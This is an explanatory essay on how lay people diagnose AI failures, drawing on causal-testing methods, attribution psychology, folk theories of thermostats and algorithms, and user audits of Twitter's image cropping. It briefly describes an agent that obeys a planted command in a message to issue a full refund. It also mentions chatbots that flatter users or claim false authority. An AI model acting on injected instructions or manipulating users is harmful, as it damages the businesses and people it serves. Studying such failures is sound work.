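# Whether Lay People Correctly Diagnose AI Failures

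## What it means to diagnose an AI failure

An AI failure is an output or action that is wrong by some stated standard, such as a shop's published refund policy. To diagnose the failure is to make a claim about its cause. People who use AI do this often, mostly without thinking of it as diagnosis. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot might decide that the question was unclear and reword it, or decide that the company has switched to a cheaper model and cancel the subscription. A diagnosis that names something other than a cause is a misattribution, and acting on it usually leaves the real fault unfixed.

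Diagnosing an AI failure is difficult partly because the symptom a user sees may not reveal the root cause. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures that users of three families of freely downloadable language models (DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen) had reported up to April 2025, and labelled symptoms and root causes separately. Crashes were by far the most common symptom, at 61.1% of reports. But 45.7% of the root causes lay in the surrounding software and hardware, such as incompatible library versions, and another 25.4% lay in the user's own settings, so a user who blamed the model for a crash would usually have been wrong. These users ran the models on their own machines, so the percentages do not apply to people using commercial chatbots, who meet different failures and can inspect far less.

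### Where a failure can arise

A shop's chatbot combines a language model with many other components, though it looks like a single thing. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that the same model can support quite different systems depending on what a company builds around it.

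Some failures come from the training data, which may contain errors, gaps or facts that have since changed. Others come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These store what the model has learned in compressed form, with some information lost. Weights can cause a failure even when the data were fine, such as when a model fills a gap with something plausible but made up. They also stay fixed while people use the product, so a chatbot does not learn from being scolded, although many users think it does.

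The model also receives other text along with the customer's question. Companies usually place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. The model also gets the earlier messages in the chat, passages that the software retrieves from the company's documents, and results from tools such as an order database. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, treats all of this text as one limited resource, because a model recalls what is in its context less accurately as the context grows. A very long chat can therefore go wrong even if no single message in it caused the failure.

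The serving software is the least visible part. It routes requests to computers, keeps track of the conversation, applies filters and uses the model's probabilities to pick each next word, often with some randomness. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in such software, describes how two simultaneous requests in one session can make it drop a whole turn of the conversation. The answer is then slightly less coherent, but nobody could distinguish this from ordinary variation without inspecting the stored history. Faults in serving software have also affected many users. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), three bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, and one of them affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware,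 and the complaints pointed to no single cause.

Last, there is the user's own request, which may be ambiguous, mistaken or missing a detail that the answer depends on.

A customer can normally inspect only the request and the visible part of the conversation. *HPFA* (2026), a study of automated methods for tracing failures, points out that an early error can also spread through later components and decisions, so that the failure appears far from the part that caused it. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen kinds of failure into three groups: reasoning failures inside the model, failures of input and context, and failures of the system and its operation. A wrong refund period could belong to any of these groups.

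### The causal test

Suppose, as an invented example, that a shop gives refunds within 30 days and its chatbot keeps telling customers that they have 60. A tester puts the same question to the chatbot 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and gets the wrong period 18 times. To find out what is responsible, the tester changes one thing, leaves everything else alone and asks another 20 times. The size of a factor's effect is then

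effect = P(failure as things are) − P(failure with that factor changed and all else fixed)

where P stands for probability, which the tester estimates from the share of runs that fail. A cause is a factor whose change, with all else fixed, makes the failure markedly rarer. The tester tries two changes: a clearer wording of the question, and a current policy page in place of an outdated one that the shop had left among the chatbot's documents.

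| Condition | Wrong answers in 20 runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 18 | – |
| Question reworded | 17 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| Outdated document replaced | 1 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |

Suppose three customers have each received the wrong answer. Priya thinks she phrased the question badly. Her diagnosis scores 0.05, but with so few runs the margin of error is about 0.2 either way. Her score is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and her diagnosis counts as a misattribution, at least for the wording the tester tried. Tom thinks the chatbot is drawing on an old policy page. His diagnosis scores 0.85 and is correct. Marta thinks the model learned the old policy in training. She is right that outdated information is involved but probably wrong about its source, since the failures nearly vanished even though the weights were the same in all three batches. To settle it, the tester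 would have to put in a newer model and leave the old page in place. If the wrong answers continued at the same rate, Marta's remedy of waiting for a better model would not have helped.

This definition of a cause comes from a family of theories in philosophy and statistics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys. They share the idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. The standard illustration is a barometer. A drop in air pressure both lowers the barometer's reading and brings on a storm, so people can use the reading to predict the storm, but forcing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one.

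A change is made "in the right way" only if it affects the outcome only through the suspected cause, does not itself result from something that also affects the outcome, and leaves the other causes as they were. Ordinary users break these conditions without noticing. A customer who opens a new chat to reword a question also clears the conversation history. One who tries again the next morning may be using a system that the company repaired overnight.

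Even specialists find it hard to hold everything else fixed. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of a running test environment at 24 points and restored each one several times with matching random seeds. The restored copies agreed with each other at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when simulated tools failed occasionally and at 20 when the tools failed more often. The snapshots had not included the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

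The same paper argues that even a careful reading of a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or only accompanied it. In one collection of attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools), Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks had arrived through the responses of online services, but 84.6% of the tasks they could classify used that channel. After adjustment, they found no sign that the channel made attacks more or less likely to succeed. Similarly, a customer who notices that the refund chatbot "always gets it wrong when I'm polite" can't tell from this whether politeness is the cause if nearly all of her messages are polite.

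Repetition also matters because a language model's output varies from run to run, so a single retry proves very little. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method for agents that changes or redraws one step, runs the agent forward many times, and compares how often the runs end badly. Customers rarely test this way. In the shop example, 3 of the 20 reworded questions got the right answer, so about one customer in seven who rewords once will see the problem disappear and may well credit the new wording, even though repeating the original question would have worked nearly as often.

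### Noticing, locating and explaining

"Diagnosing" a failure can mean at least three things, and it helps to keep them separate because a person can succeed at one but fail at the next.

The least demanding form of diagnosis is noticing that something went wrong, and even this requires a standard to compare with. A customer who has never read the refund policy believes the AI's claim of 60 days and learns of the error only at the counter, if at all. When a conversation turn is dropped, as in *FailureAtlas*, there may be nothing for the user to notice.

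Locating the source means naming the part of the system that contains the cause, and answers can be more or less exact. "It's something in their documents" and "it's the old returns page" are both correct, but the second is more precise. Researchers who build automated tools for this task score the levels of precision separately. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports both whether a method names the agent that made the decisive mistake and whether it names the exact step, since a method can pick the right agent but the wrong step. The step where the failure becomes visible is often not the one that caused it. Shah describes a support agent that reads a message with a planted command to issue a full refund, looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the money and writes a polite confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund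 is a mistake, because that step only carried out a decision made one step earlier.

Naming the mechanism goes further and explains how the part produced the failure. In the shop, the search software might rank the old returns page above the new one because its wording is closer to the way customers ask. Tom doesn't know this and can still ask the shop to take the page down, but an engineer who wants to stop the next outdated page from causing the same failure needs to know it. How good a diagnosis has to be therefore depends on what the person means to do with it, and a study that finds lay people poor at naming mechanisms does not show that they are poor at locating faults. People can also offer what sounds like a mechanism while getting the location wrong. In the shop's case, "it hallucinated" would lead everyone to look in the wrong part of the system.

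### When there are several causes

The causal test can identify more than one cause. Suppose the shop had kept both the old page and the new one, and a hidden instruction to prefer the most recent page would have cut the wrong answers from 18 to 2. Then the outdated page and the missing instruction are both causes, and two customers who blame different ones may both be right. On this account, an absence can be a cause, just as a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death.

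The effects also add up to more than the original failure rate. Removing the page lowers the rate by 0.85 and adding the instruction lowers it by 0.80, but the rate was only 0.90 to begin with. Shah addresses this problem for failures that require two faults at once. If the tester keeps one fault in place, the other looks wholly responsible, so measuring both this way counts the same damage twice. Shah uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every combination of the others. In a simulated case with a known answer, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that caused the failure and roughly zero to a third that did not, for a total very close to the true 0.91.

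Redundant causes are harder to diagnose. If the shop had stored two copies of the old page, deleting either one would have left 18 failures, and a tester who changed one factor at a time would have concluded that neither copy was a cause. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same structure in an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote caused the win. They count something as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some number N of other changes, and they set its degree of responsibility at 1/(N + 1). Five other voters have to switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter gets 1/6. Each copy of the returns page would get 1/2. In practice, a tester can treat the copies as one factor and delete both. But Tom might delete one copy, see no improvement and give up his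 correct diagnosis.

### Cause and blame

In everyday speech, people switch between asking what caused a failure and asking whose fault it was, but the two questions can have different answers. If an outdated page caused an AI system to give wrong answers, the blame might fall on the employee who forgot to remove it, a manager who gave nobody that job, or a supplier whose search tool ignores dates.

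Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between cause and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which one. That marksman is the sole cause of the death. In their account, blame depends on what each person knew, so each marksman bears one tenth of it. Psychologists add further factors, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists intention, freedom from coercion, foreknowledge, the ability to prevent the outcome and a duty to do so. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) likewise observe that judging someone causally responsible does not automatically mean judging them blameworthy or legally responsible.

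A person can correctly judge who is responsible for an AI failure without knowing what caused it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, booked flights after Air Canada's chatbot indicated that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's own policy page ruled out claims after travel. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. The member noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot. Nobody established whether the wrong text came from an old document or a scripted reply, or was generated by a model, and the case did not require it. Moffatt was right about who should pay,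 though he had no diagnosis. A survey that asks people who is responsible for an AI failure therefore doesn't measure their ability to find its cause.

### Lay people and the dispute about them

Here, a lay person is someone without training in building AI systems. This includes most doctors, lawyers and teachers who use AI at work. Programmers are harder to classify, because many have never built an AI system but know how to isolate a fault by changing one thing at a time. Much of the research on "users" has recruited programmers or students, so we should be somewhat cautious about applying its results to the general public. Experts also reason informally at times. Lin uses the term folk theory for an informal explanation of how a system works that guides how people use it, and notes that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge.

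How well lay people diagnose AI failures is disputed. One view is that they systematically blame the wrong thing and so work on changes that cannot help. Another is that their diagnoses, though often crude or incomplete, are good enough to act on. A third is that experts with only the same evidence do little better, which would make lack of evidence a bigger obstacle than lack of training.

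## The view that lay people systematically blame the wrong cause

The most pessimistic view is that lay people misdiagnose AI failures because of how they reason about causes in general, and that ignorance of AI makes the problem worse. People spend their lives explaining one another's behaviour, and they apply the same habits when a chatbot gives a wrong answer. Those habits are better suited to explaining why a colleague forgot something than why a language model connected to a folder of documents made an error. If this view is right, many people should make errors in the same direction, so the errors would not cancel out.

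The view draws on attribution theory, the part of social psychology that studies how ordinary people decide what caused an event. The theory's founders wrote mostly about exams, quarrels and games, so the predictions below extend their reasoning to AI, which they did not consider.

### What attribution theory predicts about machines

This view builds on Fritz Heider's 1958 account of common-sense psychology, in which the result of an action depends on "factors within the person and factors within the environment" (quoted in Weiner's 1985 paper, *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*). In the case of the refund chatbot that gave a wrong answer because the shop's page was outdated, the customer sees two parties to the conversation, so under Heider's division the fault could be in the chatbot or in the question. The old page is outside the model, but the customer can't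 distinguish it from the chatbot. The theory therefore predicts that the customer will blame the model for the page's error.

Harold Kelley (1967) proposed the covariation principle, under which people choose between possible causes by attributing an effect to whatever it varies with. The principle requires three kinds of information. *The How and What of Why* (McArthur, 1972) illustrates them with the example of John, who laughs at a comedian, and the same three kinds apply to the chatbot.

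| Information | John and the comedian | The refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Does almost everyone laugh at this comedian? | Do other shops' chatbots also get refund periods wrong? |
| Distinctiveness | Does John laugh at hardly any other comedian? | Does this chatbot get most other questions right? |
| Consistency | Has John almost always laughed at this comedian? | Does it get the refund period wrong almost every time? |

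If almost everyone laughs at the comedian, and John laughs at him every time but at no other comedian, the pattern points to the comedian. If hardly anyone else laughs, and John laughs every time and at every other comedian too, the cause is something about John. A customer with full information about the chatbot would know that other chatbots get the question right, and that this one gets it wrong every time but gets other questions right. That pattern correctly points to this chatbot combined with this question, but it doesn't show whether the cause is an old page or old training data, because the customer always encounters the two together.

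Most customers have much less to go on, often a single answer. Randomness can also mislead them. If the old page misleads the chatbot only three times in ten, a customer may see a wrong answer on Monday and a right one on Tuesday, even though the page was there on both days. This inconsistency makes people more likely to blame passing circumstances. In McArthur's experiment, consistency information explained 41% of the variance in how often people blamed circumstances. The predicted mistake is to think "it was a glitch" or "I must have put it badly on Monday".

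McArthur tested Kelley's model on 87 male Yale undergraduates, who read a questionnaire describing 16 actions by other people. For each action, 64 of the students also received some combination of the three kinds of information, and the other 23 received none. The students used the information largely as Kelley predicted. When it clearly pointed to the person, they attributed the action to the person 86% of the time, compared with 24% for students given no information. Consensus had the least effect, explaining 6.25% of the variance in attributions to the person, compared with 15.76% for consistency and 21.72% for distinctiveness. If people give consensus as little weight when judging machines, a customer who learns that every chatbot fails on some question will still tend to blame the one they used, even though the question itself, or text that all the models learned from, is a more likely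 cause.

The students who received no information also tended to blame the person. For four ordinary events, such as Ralph tripping over Joan's feet while dancing, they blamed the person 35 times, compared with three times for the thing the person was reacting to. In 1977 Lee Ross named this tendency the fundamental attribution error, which Stanford University's obituary of him describes as a general tendency to attribute behaviour to personality when external circumstances explain it. For a chatbot, the external circumstances include the hidden instructions, the retrieved documents and the earlier conversation. A customer sees little of this but does see a fluent speaker saying something false, and may conclude that the speaker is stupid or dishonest.

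According to the obituary, Ross also came to appreciate that whoever asks the questions, rather than whoever answers them, sets the agenda. A chatbot's user nearly always does the asking, and so decides what to ask and which details to leave out, but when the exchange goes wrong, only the chatbot's answer looks mistaken.

Weiner sorted perceived causes by locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether someone could change it at will). When a pupil fails at mathematics, lack of aptitude is an internal, stable and uncontrollable cause, while skipping revision is internal, unstable and controllable. Applying the same scheme to the refund error shows why the diagnosis matters in practice.

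| Customer's diagnosis | Locus | Stability | Who could change it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I worded it badly" | Customer | Unstable | Customer | Reword |
| "This AI is useless" | Chatbot | Stable | Nobody at hand | Give up |
| "It glitched" | Chatbot | Unstable | Nobody | Try again |
| "They've left an old page up" | Shop | Stable until someone acts | Shop | Tell the shop |

According to Weiner, people expect more failures if they blame a stable cause, but not if they blame a temporary one. Weiner cites a 1984 study of faulty products in which consumers who blamed a bad company wanted a refund, while those who blamed a bad shipment wanted an exchange.

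This reasoning can go wrong with AI because lay people often explain behaviour by traits, which are both internal and lasting. In an AI product, an external cause can outlast an internal one, since a document outside the model can remain in use for years while a company can replace the model overnight. A customer who decides that the AI "can't do policies" will expect the error to last until a better model arrives, though deleting one page would fix it that afternoon.

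Weiner adds that people could name countless causes but usually name very few. Across ten studies of success and failure, mostly at school tasks, people named ability and effort most often. When an AI fails, people are unlikely to name a dropped turn of conversation or an incompatible software library as the cause.

The theory that people assign blame according to control predicts another error. People go easier on someone who could not have prevented a bad outcome, so if a machine seems to lack control, they may look for somebody who had some. They can then settle on the company or the user without ever finding the cause. Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, tested part of this on 541 American adults. Participants read that a patient had died two weeks after brain surgery, or that they themselves had lost a lawsuit over their stolen savings. The surgeon or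 jury was either human or an "AI Robot". On a five-point scale of fairness, the AI scored 2.28 and the humans 2.72, a gap of just over a third of a standard deviation. As predicted, participants saw the AI as having less control and judged it more leniently for that reason. But they had also expected a machine to perform consistently, and their disappointment made them judge it more harshly. Overall, they judged the AI more harshly than the humans.

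### Expecting the machine to think as people do

Attribution theory was about people and has to be extended to cover machines. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose a mechanism specific to AI. They argue that, without other information, people assume the system will judge as they would.

Their participants looked at 89 photographs and chose which of two labels an image classifier, ResNet-50, had given each one. One label was correct, and the other was the classifier's mistake or, if it had made none, a label it could easily confuse with the correct one. The 41 people who saw only the photographs predicted that the classifier had chosen the correct label on 73% of trials, but it had done so for only 30 of the 89 photographs (34%).

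A further 46 people also saw a map highlighting the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the classifier. Yang and colleagues model how such a person updates a first guess with Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, c is a label, e is the highlighted map, and the sum runs over both labels. P(c | x) is the person's belief in label c before seeing the map, which the researchers took from the group without maps. p(e | c, x) measures how closely the map resembles the one the person would have drawn to justify label c. The researchers estimated it by having other participants outline the regions they thought mattered.

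Suppose someone is 80% sure the classifier chose the correct label and then sees a map that fits the wrong label four times as well. Their belief that it chose the wrong label rises from 0.2 to (0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.5, so they think a mistake is only as likely as not, despite strong evidence of one. They also interpret that evidence by asking what they would have looked at themselves. The model's predictions of participants' answers correlated with their actual answers at 0.86.

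When diagnosing an error, someone who projects in this way may look for causes that would make a person slip, such as haste or a confusing picture, and miss causes that would never affect a person. The experiment didn't test this, since it asked people to predict labels, not explain errors. The researchers also picked two-thirds of the photographs because the classifier got them wrong, which accounts for much of the gap between 73% and 34%. Anyone who believes that computers are good at recognising pictures would have given the same answers without projecting. How participants read the maps is better evidence for projection, because there the model had to predict their answers for each photograph.

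People have a related habit with language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people generalising from a right or wrong answer on one question to performance on another, across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models did not succeed and fail in the pattern people inferred. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to trust them with. A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easy one of the same type, but the language models of that time broke this pattern often enough to mislead people.

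### Extending one failure to other systems

People also generalise from one AI system to another. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, who learned that either an algorithm or a human official had made an error in a public service, such as the allocation of benefits. Participants generalised from an algorithm's error to another algorithm more than from an official's error to another official. The researchers' explanation is that people think AI systems are much more alike than humans are.

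This amounts to a diagnosis, even if nobody states it as one. A customer who hears about the refund error and then distrusts a different shop's chatbot has in effect located the cause in AI as such. If the old page was responsible, that is a misattribution, because the other shop doesn't have the page. But companies often build different products on the same model, and a failure that came from the model's weights could well turn up in both. Whether the inference is a mistake thus depends on the cause of the original failure, which participants in such studies have little chance of finding out. (Overgeneralising from one failed prompt, within a single system, is a separate habit.)

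### Who gets the blame

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) asked 34 participants who was at fault when a chatbot behaved manipulatively. Each of its eleven scenarios paired a manipulative reply, such as one that flattered the user or claimed authority the chatbot did not have, with a neutral version. When the chatbot posed as an authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it hid how it had reached an answer, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. When it flattered the user excessively, 6 blamed the user for being taken in.

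Shi and colleagues connect these differences to how participants interpreted the behaviour. Those who noticed the manipulation and thought it deceptive tended to suspect that the company had chosen it deliberately, while those who thought the behaviour seemed normal more often attributed it to the model or the user. If this is right, participants assigned blame based on their impression of the behaviour, without evidence about where it came from. The researchers did not claim to know the source either, and they define such manipulation to include both design and accident because it is often unclear which produced it.

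*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) used a more dangerous scenario. Across two online experiments, 911 participants sorted photographs of mushrooms into edible and inedible with the help of an AI app. They then imagined that they had trusted the app and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous. On a seven-point scale, participants in the second experiment blamed themselves (4.74) and the AI (4.63) about equally, the developers somewhat less (4.27) and the friend least (3.70).

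The first experiment, with 410 people, suggested that explanations reduce the blame people place on the AI. Participants whose app highlighted the important parts of each photograph and displayed similar examples gave the AI 3.72 points of blame on average, against 4.15 for those who saw only its verdict, a small difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The second experiment, with 501 people, tested three kinds of explanation separately and found no reliable effect from any of them, so the first result needs more support before anyone relies on it.

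The mushroom data also count against one popular version of the pessimistic view, that people use AI as a scapegoat. Participants who blamed the AI more did not tend to blame themselves less (the correlation was 0.01). Blame for the AI correlated with blame for its developers, at 0.63, which suggests that many participants did not distinguish much between the product and its makers.

### Bias is not yet misdiagnosis

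These experiments are weaker evidence about diagnosis than they may seem, because most of them had no true cause for participants to find. Jones-Jang and Park did not say why the patient died. Leichtmann and colleagues told participants that the app had misclassified the mushroom, but not why. By the causal test, the app's error and the decision to hand over the mushroom without asking an expert both caused the poisoning, since changing either would have prevented it. So participants who split the blame between the AI and themselves made no mistake that the researchers could detect.

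The classic studies have the same gap. McArthur used invented characters such as Ralph and Joan, and called the preference for blaming the person a bias because clumsy people like Ralph are surely no more common than clumsy people like Joan. That is a reasonable guess, but because the characters are invented, nobody can check which of them was clumsy. An article from the Goethe-Institut points out that people who blame bad behaviour on somebody's character are sometimes right.

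How often a bias leads to error depends on what usually goes wrong. Someone who blames the model for every failure is right only as often as the model is at fault. In the failure reports from people running open models on their own computers, about 71% of the root causes lay outside the model, so this person would have been right at most 29% of the time. With a well-maintained chatbot whose model sometimes invents facts, the same person might be right most of the time without reasoning any better.

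The direction of the bias is also in some doubt. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) reviews robot experiments with contradictory results. In one, people blamed a robot described as autonomous almost as much as a human, and a non-autonomous robot about as much as its surroundings. In another, people held a partner more responsible the less agency it seemed to have. Jones-Jang and Park found two opposing tendencies in a single experiment. A theory that allows blame to shift in either direction is little help in predicting which misattribution a particular customer will make.

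### A reply, and a case with a known cause

Defenders of the view can answer that they don't need to know the true cause in every study. If people base their diagnosis on something unrelated to the cause, such as how human the system seems, they can be right only by luck. Suppose failures come equally often from the training data, the weights, the other text that reaches the model, the serving software and the user's request. A person who ignores the evidence will then be right one time in five, whichever source they favour. If some sources are more common than others, such a person can be right at most as often as the most common source is the cause.

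The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only if lay people ignore evidence, and McArthur's students did not. The share of their answers naming the person as the cause rose from 24% to 86% when the facts clearly pointed to the person. McArthur cautioned that using information on request does not show that people would look for it unprompted. The pessimistic view is therefore most plausible where evidence is missing or takes effort to collect, as in most conversations with a chatbot.

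A better reply comes from *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a study in which the researchers planted the failures themselves. They did the work for an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. They paired people who had played StarCraft for 50 to 100 hours with an AI helper in a small battle game built in StarCraft II, and designed the explanations for people without a background in AI. They made the helper fail under particular conditions. One version stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines.

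Participants explained the helper's behavior in human terms, saying that it got overwhelmed or was scared of the big enemies. Some mistook a simple tendency to attack the nearest enemy for a plan with goals and tactics. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. The true cause was on record, so these are actual misattributions caused by projection, and they come closer than anything else in this literature to establishing the pessimistic view.

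This evidence is still limited. Druce and colleagues describe these reactions as recurring themes but do not count them, so we don't know what share of participants got the cause wrong. Few people would guess a rule about odd numbers of marines, and ordinary AI failures may be less arbitrary. The players also took some of their expectations from commercial games rather than from other people, and the makers of those games take care that computer-controlled characters behave sensibly.

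The wrong ideas were hard to correct, but many participants did give them up. The researchers took participants through the explanations, had them read each one aloud and reflect on it, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. Afterwards, participants better understood when the helper would fail, and they did better in the game. Many began luring enemies out of the bottom left quadrant so that the helper would keep fighting.

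## The view that lay diagnoses are good enough to act on

The StarCraft players learned to keep their AI helper fighting while knowing almost nothing about the software behind it. People who are more optimistic about lay diagnosis think this is common. Users mostly want a result, and an incomplete or even false idea about the cause can still lead to an action that works.

### A false theory that keeps people warm

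The classic evidence comes from *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), for which the anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats. He found two folk theories. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it at the level on the dial. According to the valve theory, the dial controls how fast the furnace produces heat, as a tap controls the flow of water. One man compared the thermostat to a car's accelerator. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct. The valve theory is wrong because the thermostat can only switch the furnace on or off.

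The two theories lead to different habits. A person who believes the feedback theory sets the dial and leaves it alone until they want a different temperature, such as at bedtime. A person who believes the valve theory turns the dial up high to heat a cold house faster, turns it down later, and keeps adjusting it so that the heat coming in matches the heat leaking out. Kempton illustrated this with records from two houses in New Jersey. The setting usually changed around mealtimes and bedtime in one house, and about every hour that anyone was awake in the other. But Kempton could not interview either household, and acknowledged that a family quarrel over the temperature might also explain the hourly changes.

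Acting on the valve theory works well in several ordinary situations. People who believe it turn the heating up when the weather gets colder, which helps in the many houses where draughty rooms cool down despite the thermostat. They also set the dial high when they come in from the cold. The furnace runs no harder, but the extra-warm air makes them comfortable sooner, while the walls and furniture are still warming up. They correctly expect a higher setting to use more fuel, though the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat to the outside. They therefore conclude, also correctly, that turning the heating down at night saves fuel. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who reasoned from the feedback theory, insisted that reheating the house would use more fuel than keeping it warm all night.

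People who act on the valve theory fiddle with the dial needlessly and waste some fuel when they forget to turn it back down. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the theory, but the evidence was only interviews with 12 people and two small surveys, one of them in Wales. Some people hardly act on any theory. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* examined a year of records from 47 flats and found that about a quarter of the households barely touched their heating controls.

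Kempton's comparison is also somewhat unfair to the feedback theory. Someone who believes it can still turn the dial up when they feel cold, and the husband's mistake was about how houses lose heat, not about how thermostats work. Still, the study shows that people can know which control to use and which way to turn it while being wrong about how it works. The error does little harm because there is only one dial and people soon feel whether turning it has helped. A chatbot user who gets a wrong answer could change many things, and may never find out whether the next answer is right.

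### Theories that lead to experiments

Social media users form folk theories, their own explanations of how an algorithm chooses the posts they see. Motahhare Eslami, Michael DeVito and other researchers studied these theories in the 2010s. DeVito's group looked at Twitter users who organised around a hashtag to resist the move to an algorithmic timeline. Eslami's group proposed that designers add "seams", visible hints about what the software is doing, to help users form better theories. Shen, DeVos and colleagues build on this research in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), arguing that folk theories affect what people do whether or not they are true, and are useful because they give users hypotheses to test.

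A group of TikTok users came to believe that the app's main feed was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, so they commented on those videos to boost them. Extra attention probably helps a video whatever is holding it back, so the tactic could work even if the theory was wrong. In 2019 some YouTube creators suspected that the site was withholding advertising from videos with LGBTQ+ content, and they tested their suspicion by collecting keywords, trying new examples and checking one another's findings.

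### Everyday auditing

Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday auditing" for people detecting, investigating and trying to explain harmful behaviour in a system while using it for ordinary purposes. Typically, someone stumbles on a problem and tells others, the group proposes and tests explanations, and sometimes the company changes something. In the 15 cases the researchers collected, a few of the users were professors or programmers, but many had no relevant expertise.

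Users are good at noticing problems because they are numerous and use software in situations that developers didn't foresee. One product team spent months reducing race and gender bias in its image-captioning software, and learned only after launch that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into congratulations when the recipients were from certain countries, such as Lebanon. DeVos and colleagues later ran behavioural studies of how users find such problems, alone and in groups, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). Non-experts have also corrected image classifiers, and user complaints have uncovered software faults in chatbots.

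How much reasoning an audit requires depends on the harm. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as gorillas, one example was enough, because the app should never do that. Showing that a system treats one group worse than another takes many comparisons. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, searched for her own name on Google and saw an advert suggesting that she had an arrest record. She had to search for many other names to find out whether such adverts appeared more often beside names associated with Black people.

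### Twitter's image cropping

The complaints about how Twitter cropped photographs also depended on comparisons. In September 2020 a user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, and the preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin. The user swapped the two sides of the picture, got the same result and suspected that the software preferred lighter skin.

Others joined in and, in effect, applied the causal test. One person put the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a long, narrow picture and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that his red tie might be the reason, a user swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. People also varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs.

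However, the software always cropped a given picture the same way, so everyone who reposted the Obama picture was repeating a single observation. Startling results also tend to spread further than dull ones. The researcher Vinay Prabhu ran a more systematic test with 92 pairs of faces on a white background. The software chose the Black face 52 times and the white face 40 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to VentureBeat's *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*, Prabhu worried that people would use the figures to deny any racism.

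Twitter had tested the system for bias before introducing it. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes 200 trials for each pair of groups and reports no racial or gender bias. But with 200 trials, chance can move the result by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the test would probably have missed a modest bias.

The software used recordings of eye movements to estimate how likely people were to look at each part of a picture, and centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Twitter's follow-up analysis, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) joined random pairs of celebrity photographs and recorded which person the software chose, repeating this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane ran 500 trials per pair in the long, narrow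 format of the Obama picture. They also collected 336 full-length red-carpet photographs of women, because users had complained that previews cut off women's heads and showed their bodies.

| What users suspected | What the tests found | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| The software prefers white faces to Black ones | It chose the white person in 54% of Twitter's pairs. In the long format, it chose white men over Black men 59% of the time and white women over Black women 82% | Yes |
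| It prefers men to women | It chose the woman in 58% of Twitter's pairs | No, the reverse |
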